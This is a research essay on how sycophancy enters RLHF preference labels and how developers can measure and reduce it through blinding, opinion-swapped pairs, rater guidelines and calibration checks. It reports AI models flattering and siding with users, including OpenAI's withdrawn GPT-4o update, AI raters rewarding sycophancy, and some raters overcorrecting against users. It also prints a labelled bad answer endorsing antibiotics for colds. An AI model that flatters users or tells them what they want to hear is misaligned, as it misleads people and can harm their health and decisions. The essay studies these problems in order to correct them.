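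Anthropic also briefly had workers review each other's conversations and rate each pair of replies, so some pairs had labels from both the conversation's author and an independent reviewer. This was for quality control, but the researchers found that agreement between author and reviewer was a poor measure of conversation quality, partly because authors who chose difficult topics got lower agreement. They did not report whether authors chose agreeable replies more often than reviewers did, which would have tested the conjecture directly.

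Comparing hh-rlhf with other datasets can't settle the matter, because they also differ in their prompts, models and raters.

#### User feedback in GPT-4o

The most prominent case of training on users' own ratings is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished.

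OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift.

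This fits the conjecture, since the people rating the answers had written the prompts and often had a personal stake in them. It doesn't test the conjecture, though, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and did not report how much the ratings contributed. A thumbs-up also differs from a preference label, because the user judges a single answer and most users can decline to rate. The ratings don't show whether users believed the flattering answers or just enjoyed them.

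OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response and released the update. A trial based on users' reactions to their own conversations is unlikely to catch a fault that those users enjoy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users clearly preferred AI that validates them unconditionally, across different scenarios and kinds of people.

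### Evidence that blinding works

No published experiment seems to have compared preference labels from human raters who saw the user's opinion with labels from raters who did not. Labelling projects that call their raters "blinded" have usually hidden something other than the user's opinion. The annotators in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), for instance, did not know which model had written each answer, but they saw the user's full prompt.

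A developer could run the missing experiment inexpensively by taking mixed pairs with known correct answers and randomly assigning raters to the original or the neutral version. If blinding raised label accuracy from 60% to 70% when the user is wrong, about 350 independent labels in each group would usually be enough to detect the improvement.

Hiding the user's opinion may help more with AI raters than with people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used 100 questions written to express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People preferred the more sycophantic answer about 50% of the time, while AI raters preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. The 50% figure doesn't show that people were unbiased, because without the stated opinion they might have chosen the same answer less often, for example 30% of the time.

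The nearest direct test is Christian and Mazor's experiment on 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing about cleaning. They asked two AI models to say which side they supported, and varied only which side was the user's and which came first. Presenting a side as the user's own shifted GPT-4.1's support for it by 9.3 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn 99% confidence in one party into 99% confidence in the other. The shift was 16.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

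Instructions did not remove the bias. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which side was the user's, or to imagine not knowing, left a significant bias towards the user, and telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.9 against the user. Copies of the models that weren't told which side was the user's could not favour the user. When the original models received those copies' verdicts, they were much less biased than under any of the instructions. This is good evidence that blinding reduces bias more than instructions do for those two models, but both are now old, and they were judging disputes with no known correct answer.

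#### Clinical trials

Medicine has much more evidence on human judges. In many trials, an assessor decides how well each patient is doing. An assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment is in a similar position to a rater who knows what the user wants to hear.

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reviews studies that compared blinded with unblinded assessment. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times that from blinded assessors, with a plausible range of 0.43 to 0.96. For example, if blinded assessors found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically find about 0.51. On subjective scales, unblinded assessors also exaggerated the benefit, by 0.23 standard deviations. An analysis that combined subjective and objective outcomes found almost no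 difference. If preference labelling is similar, blinding should matter most when raters must judge subjectively which answer is better.

A newer review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, covers more than 1,500 trials for each type of outcome. It rates the evidence from comparisons between trials as low-certainty. Comparisons of blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial are more convincing, and from these the review concludes with moderate certainty that unblinded assessment probably exaggerates benefits.

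Patients in trials sometimes rate their own symptoms, which is similar to author-coupled labelling. Unblinded patients cause more bias than unblinded assessors, according to *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile*. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that patients' own ratings are exaggerated by 0.56 standard deviations, more than twice the figure for assessors. This gives the conjecture some indirect support. The parallel is limited, though, because patients who know they are being treated may really feel better, while a user's belief that muscle turns into fat has no effect on whether the claim is true.

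The medical evidence is mixed. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* reports that a lack of blinding can bias subjective outcomes, but that the direction and size of the bias are unpredictable. The many reviewers who supplied its data may have judged blinding inconsistently, which could have hidden a clearer pattern. Medical assessors may want a treatment to succeed, while a crowdworker has little reason to care whether a user is right, so a lack of blinding could bias preference labels less.

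#### Forensic examination

Forensic examiners are a closer match for raters who know the facts but let context influence them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. After hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, they changed 17% of their earlier judgements. The prints and the examiners' expertise were the same both times, so a lack of knowledge can't easily explain the changes. Some of the changes might have happened anyway, because examiners are not perfectly consistent.

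The effect also occurs outside fingerprint examination. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, in which confirmation bias influenced examiners. It also identifies ambiguity as one of the main factors in whether context changes a decision. A developer who can blind only some labels should therefore start with the pairs that raters find hardest to tell apart.

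## Rating the same answers with the user's opinion reversed

Blinding removes the influence of a user's opinion but doesn't show how strong that influence was. To measure it, a developer can write two versions of a prompt that differ only in which opinion the user states (an opinion-swapped pair) and have raters judge the same two answers under each version. If the raters' preference changes to match the stated opinion, the opinion is affecting the labels.

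### How to run the check

Suppose one answer says that muscle can't turn into fat and the other says that it does. Each rater sees the two answers under one of three prompts:

- "I don't think muscle turns into fat when people stop training. Does it?"
- "I think muscle turns into fat when people stop training. Does it?"
- "Does muscle turn into fat when people stop training?"

The two opinions should match in length, certainty and claimed expertise, or any difference in the labels could come from those rather than from the reversal. The answers can't contain phrases like "You're right", which would make sense with only one of the opinions.

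The developer then randomly assigns each rater one version of each pair. A rater who saw both might notice the swap and repeat the first choice to look consistent, which would hide the bias. Each rater should get a mix of versions across many pairs, scattered among ordinary tasks, with the answers in random order. An AI rater can judge every version, as long as each judgement is made in a fresh session.

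### Separating content from agreement

Suppose the accurate answer wins 80% of the time when the user shares its view and 55% when the user opposes it. The log-odds are ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 and ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. If we assume that the raters' preference for the accurate answer's content (c) and the pull of agreement (a) simply add, then

c + a = 1.39 when the user shares the accurate view

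c − a = 0.20 when the user opposes it

The mean of the two log-odds is c = 0.79, which corresponds to a win rate of about 69%. Half their difference is a = 0.59.

Log-odds are more useful here than the raw gap of 25 percentage points, which depends on how easy the pair is to judge. If c were 3, the same pull toward agreement would move the win rate only from 97% to 92%.

The pull is closely related to the mixed-pair bias statistic that Shapira and colleagues define. For a single pair, that statistic is the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. It equals a − c = −0.20 when the user is wrong and a + c = 1.39 when the user is right, and the average of the two is a. When a is larger than c, the agreeing answer wins under both versions, so the rater's choice follows the user.

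The neutral prompt tests whether the effects of content and agreement add. If they do, and agreeing with the user raises an answer's log-odds of winning as much as disagreeing lowers them, the accurate answer should win about 69% of the time when the user states no opinion, a log-odds of 0.79. Suppose it wins 78% of the time instead, a log-odds of 1.27. Sharing the user's view then raises the log-odds by only 0.12, while opposing it lowers them by 1.07. These raters would mainly be reluctant to contradict a user, and 0.79 would understate how much they prefer the accurate answer's content.

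### Telling bias from ordinary inconsistency

People often change their answers even when the task stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Changes in wording that should not matter also affect ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how people had rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

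One changed label is therefore weak evidence of agreement bias. In the example, if one rater judges each version, the two labels will differ 47% of the time. If there were no agreement bias and the win rate were 69% under both versions, they would still differ 43% of the time.

The direction of the changes is much more informative. Among 500 similar pairs, about 180 would change in the direction of the user's opinion and 55 against it. With no pull, about 107 would change each way. Half the logarithm of 180 / 55 is 0.59, which recovers the pull from one label per version. This works even if some pairs are much harder than others, as long as the pull is the same for all of them. Averaging the win rates across easy and hard pairs before taking log-odds would make the pull look too small.

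Measuring the pull on a single pair takes many labels. With 20 raters for each version, the estimate of 0.59 would have a plausible range of about −0.1 to 1.3, so 40 labels would not be enough to rule out zero. The check is therefore better suited to auditing a sample of the data than to testing every label.

### What to do with the result

The simplest way to handle pairs on which the preference follows the user's opinion is to discard them. This mostly removes hard questions, where a reward model has the most to learn, because the same bias toward the user's opinion changes the win rate most when raters otherwise have little preference between the answers. Those questions can be kept if the pairs are relabelled by raters who have a reference answer or who can't see the user's opinion.

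The developer can also average the results and attach the same target, a 69% chance that the accurate answer wins, to both versions of the prompt. The reward model then learns to score the accurate answer 0.79 higher whichever opinion the user states. Trained on the original labels, it would learn a lead of 1.39 under one opinion and 0.20 under the other. Keeping only the majority winner would hide this difference, since the accurate answer wins under both versions.

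The same data can identify raters who favor agreement unusually often. If the developer assigns the two opinionated versions at random, a rater who ignores the user's opinion should choose the agreeing answer half the time on average, regardless of how much the rater knows. At the win rates in the example, raters choose it 62.5% of the time, and about 100 pairs are usually enough to distinguish that rate from 50%. The developer can then retrain the rater, or down-weight or remove their labels.

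Ghafouri and colleagues recommend handling an inconsistency according to its cause. They would exclude or downweight a response that reflects no real preference, but improve the task if people are forming preferences on the spot from whatever the wording draws their attention to. They say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting labels this way produces better reward models.

### Consistent labels that are wrong

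Like blinding, this check does nothing about self-agreement, so raters can pass it and still choose the wrong answer. If most of them believe that muscle turns into fat, the accurate answer might win 25% of the time under both versions. The pull is then zero and c is −1.10, so averaging would teach the reward model the misconception. The term c covers everything that stays the same when the opinion changes, including the raters' own beliefs and their preference for longer or friendlier answers. The developer still needs some pairs with known correct answers.

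### Labels that should follow the opinion

A user's opinion sometimes rightly changes which answer is better. Suppose both answers say muscle can't turn into fat, but one is a single sentence and the other explains at length where the misconception comes from. The longer answer is more useful to someone who holds the misconception, while someone who already knows the truth may prefer the short one.

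A user's tastes and circumstances can also change which answer is correct. *PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark that uses paired situations to test whether an assistant lets a remembered preference guide its reply only when it should. Two annotators checked 200 pairs, and both confirmed a contrast between the situations in 196. A developer who discarded every label that changed with context would lose many correct ones.

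The check is therefore most useful for mixed pairs about a factual claim, where raters should reject the false answer regardless of what the user believes. Even there, a shift in ratings toward the user's opinion doesn't prove that raters want to please the user, since raters who don't know the answer may reasonably trust that opinion.

### SWAY: reversing an opinion given to an AI rater

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how far six AI models followed opposite opinions. One of their three tasks resembles preference labelling. A model saw a question and two answers, A and B, followed by a remark such as "It's certainly A" or "It's certainly not A", and chose the better answer. They scored each model with

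S = log₁₀ [(P(A, remark favours A) + τ) / (P(A, remark opposes A) + τ)]

where each P is the share of 500 prompts on which the model chose A after that kind of remark. The constant τ, one millionth, prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the remark made no difference on average, and a score of 1 means that the model chose A ten times as often when the remark favoured it.

On this task, average scores ranged from 0.25 (about 1.8 times as often) for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.35 for Mistral Large 3. The models were less swayed when judging who was at fault in a personal conflict, with averages between 0.13 and 0.52. On debate questions such as whether video games make children smarter, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned very slightly against the stated opinion, at −0.06, while two other models scored about 0.65. Remarks that expressed more certainty generally had more effect.

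The remarks were about which answer was better, whereas a user's opinion is usually about the subject of the question. The result shows that AI raters follow hints about which answer to prefer. Those hints may be easier to follow than a user's belief about muscle and fat.

A single phrasing can also skew the averages. Mistral scored 5.97 on one of the twelve phrasings, close to the maximum of 6, which means it chose A about 93% of the time when the remark favoured A and never when the remark opposed it. If the phrasings count equally, this one contributes more than a third of Mistral's average.

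S also depends on which answer the researcher calls A, because it compares probabilities instead of odds. In the earlier example, S is 0.16 if A is the accurate answer (80% against 55%) and 0.35 if A is the false one (45% against 20%), while the pull in log-odds is 0.59 in both cases.

Bhalla and Gligorić also used the swap to reduce the bias, by giving the models ten worked examples that reasoned about what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. On debate questions with strongly stated opinions, Claude Opus's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made one of them more sycophantic. The worked examples also reduced most models' scores on the answer-comparison task, but Claude Haiku began to lean against the stated opinion and Gemma 3 4B became more sycophantic at medium certainty. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still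 responded to real evidence after seeing the examples.

This seems to conflict with Christian and Mazor's finding that a model remained biased when asked to imagine not knowing which side the user was on. The worked examples and explicit reasoning steps may explain the difference, although the two studies also used different models and questions.

### ELEPHANT: telling a conflict from the other side

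Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, reversed the user's whole position in a dispute. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters the forum had judged not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. The researchers asked eleven models for a one-word verdict on each narrator and counted how often a model found neither side at fault.

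Having a model judge both sides helps distinguish sycophancy from unusual moral views. A model that clears a wrongdoer may just have different standards from the forum's, but clearing both narrators suggests it is siding with whoever tells the story. The models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs on average, with rates from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

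Leniency could produce a similar result, since a model that cleared 69% of narrators at random would clear both sides in 48% of pairs. Cheng and colleagues also tested a remedy, rewriting the posts in the third person, and their results suggest that siding with the user is only part of the explanation. The rate fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and it rose by a point for Llama 3.3 70B. The models may have been responding to a story slanted in the narrator's favour or been reluctant to blame anyone.

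In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student audit of the benchmark, Wang found that 52% of the posts had lost important details when rewritten from another point of view. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. Developers who use an AI model to write opinion-swapped prompts should therefore have a person check that the facts stay the same.

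The result can also depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* tested newer models on 1,000 of the pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through its API but 43.0% through its public chat website. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides more often on its website than through its API. An AI rater needs testing under the settings it will use for labelling.

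There seems to be no published test in which ordinary reward models scored the same two answers under opposite user opinions. Fein and colleagues ran half of this test by comparing scores with and without a user's wrong suggestion. Researchers have also measured a related framing gap in reward models that use written rubrics.

### The closest tests on people

No published study seems to have used opinion-swapped pairs on human raters. The nearest experiment, reported in *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), swapped authorship labels instead. In it, 556 people read pairs of short passages, one by the writer Raymond Queneau in translation and one by GPT-4, and chose which better matched a given style. Separate groups saw correct, reversed or no authorship labels, so nobody could notice the swap. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

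| Raters | AI passage chosen, correct labels | AI passage chosen, reversed labels | AI passage chosen, no labels | No-label rate if effects add | Pull of the label (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47.8% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 54.7% | 0.28 |
| AI models | 29.8% | 64.1% | 49.4% | 46.5% | 0.72 |

The last two columns apply the earlier arithmetic to the published results. For people, the predicted rate without labels is within a percentage point of the real one, so the assumption that the two effects add worked well. For the AI models, the prediction is about three points off. The experiment also shows that the method is practical with ordinary participants. But a preference for human writing is a different bias from siding with a user, so the figure of 0.28 can't be applied to preference labels.

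In another study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate AI answers. Approval averaged less than 10% lower for answers that presented both sides than for answers that argued for the participant's own side. This suggests that raters have a fairly weak preference for answers that agree with them over balanced ones on questions of values, where neither side is factually wrong. The users' opinions also varied, but the AI models wrote new answers for each prompt, so the study can't show how people would rate the same answer if the user's opinion were reversed.

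## Guidelines that tell raters to reward honest disagreement

An opinion swap can show that raters favour the user's view, but not why. They may be following their instructions as they understand them. If a guideline says only to choose the more helpful answer, a rater can reasonably decide that a supportive reply helps the user more than a correction, even when they know the correction is right. In that case, a developer could reduce the bias by rewriting the guideline, which costs much less than preparing reference answers or holding debates.

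### The case for telling raters what to reward

Most people who know that muscle doesn't turn into fat can see what is wrong with a reply that agrees with a user who says it does. Human labels fail to discourage this kind of agreement only if raters can't spot it, or spot it and don't mark it down. Clear instructions should fix the second problem. The developer would tell raters not to reward agreement with a mistaken user, show them a few good and bad answers, and include plenty of prompts on which the assistant is likely to agree too readily. If ordinary raters can recognise plain sycophancy, which seems likely, training on their labels should then remove most of it.

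A guideline that rewards honest disagreement will have little effect if raters rarely see prompts to which it applies. Such prompts matter because language models already show some sycophancy before RLHF when prompted to act as assistants, so ordinary labels may be failing to remove it as well as sometimes rewarding it. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, only 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts were requests for opinionated content, and the published tags don't show how often users stated a mistaken belief.

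This argument applies only to sycophancy that raters can recognise. Telling raters to prefer the truth helps little if they don't know which answer is true, which may be why Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers did worse on harder misconceptions. Instructions should therefore work best on raters who know the facts but side with the user anyway. A direct test would give two groups of raters different guidelines for the same mixed pairs, but nobody seems to have published one.

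Raters also need to agree on what counts as sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators applied a written rubric to 48 interactions. They checked whether the user had given a cue about what they wanted to hear, whether the answer had shifted towards it, and whether the shift had made the answer worse as a source of knowledge. Pairs of annotators reached the same final classification 86.1% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Alpha was only 0.46 for the seemingly simple question of whether the user had given a cue. Two of the annotators helped write the paper, so ordinary raters might agree less.

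### What published guidelines say

OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors put helpfulness first when labeling training data but not in the final evaluations, so the reward model was trained on different priorities from those the researchers used to judge the finished assistant. A contractor who chose a supportive but wrong answer for the training data may have been following the instructions.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, found no statement of which goal took priority for GPT-4 and later work. It also describes the InstructGPT labelling screen, where contractors scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered specific questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, before ranking the answers. With a single quality score, each rater has to decide how much a false claim should lower the score.

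OpenAI now publishes a much longer document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version says that the assistant may politely push back instead of agreeing to everything, and that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests of how well models follow the Model Spec.

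The April 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) explains that broad goals are not enough because helping the user and preventing harm can conflict. It therefore gives each instruction a level of authority, and instructions with more authority override those with less. Labelling guidelines need a similar way to settle conflicts. The Spec describes how an assistant should behave, so a developer who wants to use it for labelling still has to decide which answer raters should prefer when one is kinder and the other is more accurate.

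*Beacon* (2025), a benchmark for sycophancy, told annotators to put nuanced reasoning based on evidence ahead of polish or tone. This should help correct answers that seem a little cold. But reasoning that looks good can still support a false conclusion, as in the highly persuasive sycophantic answers that Sharma and colleagues selected.

Guidelines might also affect agreement without mentioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined this possibility with AI judges by emphasising or suppressing one value at a time, such as analytical thoroughness.

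### A short example

A guideline for prompts in which the user states a belief could look like this:

1. Before you compare the answers, decide whether the user's claim is true, false or uncertain. Look it up if you aren't sure.
2. If the claim is false and the error matters, choose the answer that corrects it, even if the other answer is friendlier.
3. If the claim is true, choose the answer that accepts it. Don't give credit for finding something to dispute.
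4. If good evidence points both ways, choose the answer that makes this clear.
5. If the answers are equally accurate, choose the one that is kinder and more useful to this user.
6. Respect the user's tastes and circumstances. Someone who dislikes running doesn't need correcting.
7. Write one sentence explaining what is wrong with the answer you rejected.

Raters also need an example. Suppose a user writes, "I keep leftover antibiotics because they clear up my colds in a few days. Should I take them at the first sneeze, or wait until I feel worse?"

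| | Answer |
|---|---|
| Good | I wouldn't take them for a cold. Colds come from viruses, and antibiotics only work on bacteria. Most colds improve within several days anyway, which is probably why the tablets seem to help. Rest and fluids will make you more comfortable. |
| Bad | It's smart to plan ahead! Starting at the first sneeze gives the antibiotics the best chance of stopping the cold early. If you wait, it may take longer to clear. |

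The bad answer is polite and answers exactly what the user asked, so a rater who puts helpfulness first might choose it. The good answer corrects the belief behind the question and explains why that belief seemed right, without scolding the user.

### Whether instructions change people's judgements

Telling raters to be fair may do very little. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two kinds of instruction given to people with strong views on the death penalty. Participants read evidence that seemed to support or undermine the claim that the death penalty deters murder. In an earlier experiment, evidence on either side had left people more convinced of what they already believed.

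*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes an experiment that compared two instructions. The researchers asked some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The participants who tried to be unbiased showed the same bias as people in an earlier experiment. Those who considered the opposite no longer rated studies more highly for agreeing with their views, and those views did not become more extreme.

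Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants in all, and in both, considering the opposite worked better than trying to be fair. One of the experiments examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Considering the opposite also worked when the researchers gave no explicit instruction and instead used materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious.

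These results suggest that people often want to be fair but need a method. A labelling guideline could turn the method into two questions:

- Would you accept this answer's reasoning if it led to the opposite conclusion?
- Would you choose the same answer if the user had claimed the opposite?

The first question addresses self-agreement and is close to what Lord and colleagues tested. The second addresses siding with the user and requires the rater to do an opinion swap mentally. People find it hard to ignore an opinion they have seen, but reasoning about a different case, as these questions require, may be easier.

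The experiments measured whether people treated both sides evenly, not whether they reached the right answer. A rater can apply the same standard to both replies about muscle and fat and still not know which is true. Treating both sides evenly may also be the wrong goal when one side has much better evidence.

Raters may not keep using the method without help. Peloghitis and Smith, who write about teaching critical thinking, report that teaching people about biases does not reliably reduce them. They cite the view that a strategy is unlikely to achieve much if people must learn it and then apply it alone when making a judgement. A developer should therefore put the questions on the labelling screen and require an answer, instead of covering them once in training.

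Work on crowdworkers comes closer to preference labelling. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju had workers identify biased statements and compared the annotations with the workers' own opinions on the same topics. In a 2019 follow-up, they found that workers with strong opinions tended to produce biased annotations, and that experienced workers also struggled to put their opinions aside. They tested reminders and nudges tailored to individual workers, and reported that such bias could be reduced.

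This result seems more encouraging than the death penalty experiment, where telling people to "be unbiased" failed, perhaps because a reminder during the task is more specific than a general request to be fair. But whether a statement is biased is partly subjective, so the follow-up provides little evidence about raters who lack factual knowledge. To tailor a nudge to a rater's opinion, the developer also has to ask for that opinion first, which takes time but lets the developer measure self-agreement.

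#### Briefing raters about the AI

Raters' choices also depend on what they think the AI can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. Before starting, one group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but one was faster and the other left more room for error.

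The fast clip is better if the car can copy it perfectly, but the cautious clip is better if the car is likely to make mistakes. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the competent driving did (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes would have the stronger preference for caution about two times in three. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either, so it isn't clear which video had more influence.

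The researchers analysed only answers that participants were extremely confident in, and excluded many of the original 259 participants for failing quality checks. The crash video may also have made people more cautious about driving in general. However, when asked what the car still needed to learn, people who had seen the crashes expressed more concern about its safety.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an AI's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour. For sycophancy, a developer could show raters how the assistant has recently replied to mistaken users. The sample should be representative, because showing only the worst flattery would manipulate raters instead of informing them, and might make them distrust every answer that agrees with a user. The study did not measure label accuracy or involve users with opinions, so the benefit for preference labels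 is a guess.

### Instructions for AI raters

An AI rater can reread the guideline for every label, so forgetting it isn't a problem. Sharma and colleagues tested something similar on the Claude 2 preference model. They added a short exchange to the start of each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. They used the preference model, with and without this exchange, to choose the best of up to 32 answers.

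When the user asked for the truth, the preference model consistently chose less sycophantic answers. It also did somewhat better on the set of common misconceptions, though not as well as a perfect judge. The researchers collected no new labels, so the model must already have been able to favour truth more strongly when a user asked for it. Human raters may make the same distinction and assume that a user who hasn't asked for the truth would prefer support. A guideline could tell them to assume that every user wants accurate answers.

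#### When a written principle is not enough

*From Constitutions to Control* shows how an AI rater can reward sycophancy even after reading an instruction against it. The researchers gave three AI models Claude's constitution, a long document by Anthropic on how its AI should behave. Each model ranked a set of answers by repeatedly picking the one that best followed the constitution from those remaining. The researchers scored the answers on 89 criteria drawn from the document, then fitted weights for these criteria to best predict each model's rankings.

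The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B, so raters given the same written principle rewarded, ignored or penalised sycophancy. Gemma's positive weight means that more sycophancy predicted a higher rank when the other criteria were equal, not that Gemma usually preferred the sycophantic answer.

The principle was only one of many. About 60% of the 329 criteria that the researchers originally extracted from the constitution came from its sections on avoiding harm and being helpful. Sycophancy can also be impossible to detect from a single answer. If a user loves a poem and the assistant rates it 4 out of 5, the rating could be honest or flattering.

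To tell the difference, the researchers removed the user's opinion from the prompt and had a fresh copy of the assistant answer it. An AI grader then scored how far the original answer had moved from the fresh one, from 0 (no meaningful shift) to 4 (a completely different assessment), and judged whether it had moved towards or away from what the user wanted to hear. Gemma ranked the answers without this comparison. A labelling protocol could provide one by showing raters the assistant's reply to a neutral version of the prompt. That reply might be wrong too, but a large difference would be a reason for the rater to look more closely.

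The researchers also tested the finished assistants by asking each one to rate poems, maths solutions and arguments out of 5, once with a user who liked the text and once with a user who disliked it. They subtracted the average rating in the second case from the average in the first and called the difference the framing gap. For example, an assistant that averaged 3.9 when users liked the texts and 3.1 when they disliked them would have a gap of 0.8.

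They then penalised sycophancy directly:

new reward = original reward − β × σ × (shift towards the user + shift away from the user)

σ is the standard deviation of the original reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 1, each point of shift lowers an answer's reward by one standard deviation. For each training prompt, the researchers selected the candidate with the highest new reward and trained the assistant on these answers.

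Stronger penalties substantially reduced the framing gap for all three models. The gap also shrank on arguments, although the sycophancy training used only poems and maths solutions. The strongest penalties brought the gap below those of the other models tested, but didn't eliminate it. One reason is that the grader sometimes gave a more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score, so even a very large penalty could favour that answer.

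The penalty changes the reward but not the labels. It worked here because the researchers had measured sycophancy separately from the rest of each answer's quality. A developer who had only the winner of each pair would not know that the guideline had failed.

### Rewarding contradiction for its own sake

Raters who try hard to avoid sycophancy may start to reward disagreement even when the user is right. Suppose they originally choose correctly on 90% of mixed pairs when the user is right and 60% when the user is wrong. A new guideline then raises their log-odds of choosing the disagreeing answer by the same amount on every pair.

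| Push towards disagreement (log-odds) | Accuracy, user right | Accuracy, user wrong | Agreement gap | Label accuracy (50% right) | Label accuracy (80% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 75% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 73% | 10 points | 78% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 87% | −20 points | 77% | 71% |

The guideline gives raters no new knowledge, so it corrects some labels but makes others wrong. A moderate push raises overall accuracy if users are right half the time, but lowers it if they are right 80% of the time. The strong push reverses the bias. Some AI raters have overcorrected this way. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user.

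*From Constitutions to Control* uses the term "performative independence" for judgements that shift away from the user's wishes, so its penalty covers shifts both toward and away from them. The researchers first identified sycophancy by features such as praise. They replaced this criterion because praise can be deserved, and because training against praise could make an assistant less warm without making its judgement more independent. Guidelines for human raters should likewise tell them to check whether a compliment is accurate, not whether the answer contains one.

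*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, instructs its AI judge to fault an assistant for giving in to pressure without hearing any new reasons, and also for refusing to change its position after the user provides good ones. The judge treats inflated criticism as a fault, just like inflated praise.

*Beacon* gives GPT-4o a riskier prompt, with instructions to compare two answers with "zero tolerance" for hedging and to value directness over social grace. This should help when one answer is evasive and the other is right. But if a user is sure that a disputed diet works, the accurate answer may be that the evidence is mixed, and a rater following this prompt could instead prefer an answer that confidently rejects the user's claim.

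A developer can check for overcorrection by including mixed pairs with known correct answers and making the user right in half of them. Raters who have started to favor disagreement automatically will do worse than they did under the old guideline on the pairs where the user is right, even as their accuracy improves on the others.

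## Screening and weighting raters by calibration

Some raters judge better than others, even with the same guidelines. A developer can choose whose labels to collect or give some raters' labels more weight. Besides accuracy, it helps to select for calibration, the match between how confident raters say they are and how often they are right. A calibrated rater's doubts show which labels need review.

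Suppose a rater knows the topic in half of the pairs, labels 95% of those correctly, and guesses on the rest. If the rater marks which labels are guesses, the developer can keep the others and send the guessed pairs to someone with a reference answer. Otherwise, the developer has to treat every label as 72.5% reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters answer "unsure" without penalty, since a forced choice may not reflect any preference.

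### Gold items and the Brier score

Developers can measure raters' calibration by mixing gold items, which have a known correct answer, into the ordinary labelling tasks. The rater picks an answer and states the probability that it is right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the rater was right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and a rater who always says 50% scores 0.25.

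Suppose Ana is right 70% of the time and always says 70%, while Ben is right 75% of the time and always says 99%.

Ana: 0.70 × 0.30² + 0.30 × 0.70² = 0.21

Ben: 0.75 × 0.01² + 0.25 × 0.99² ≈ 0.245

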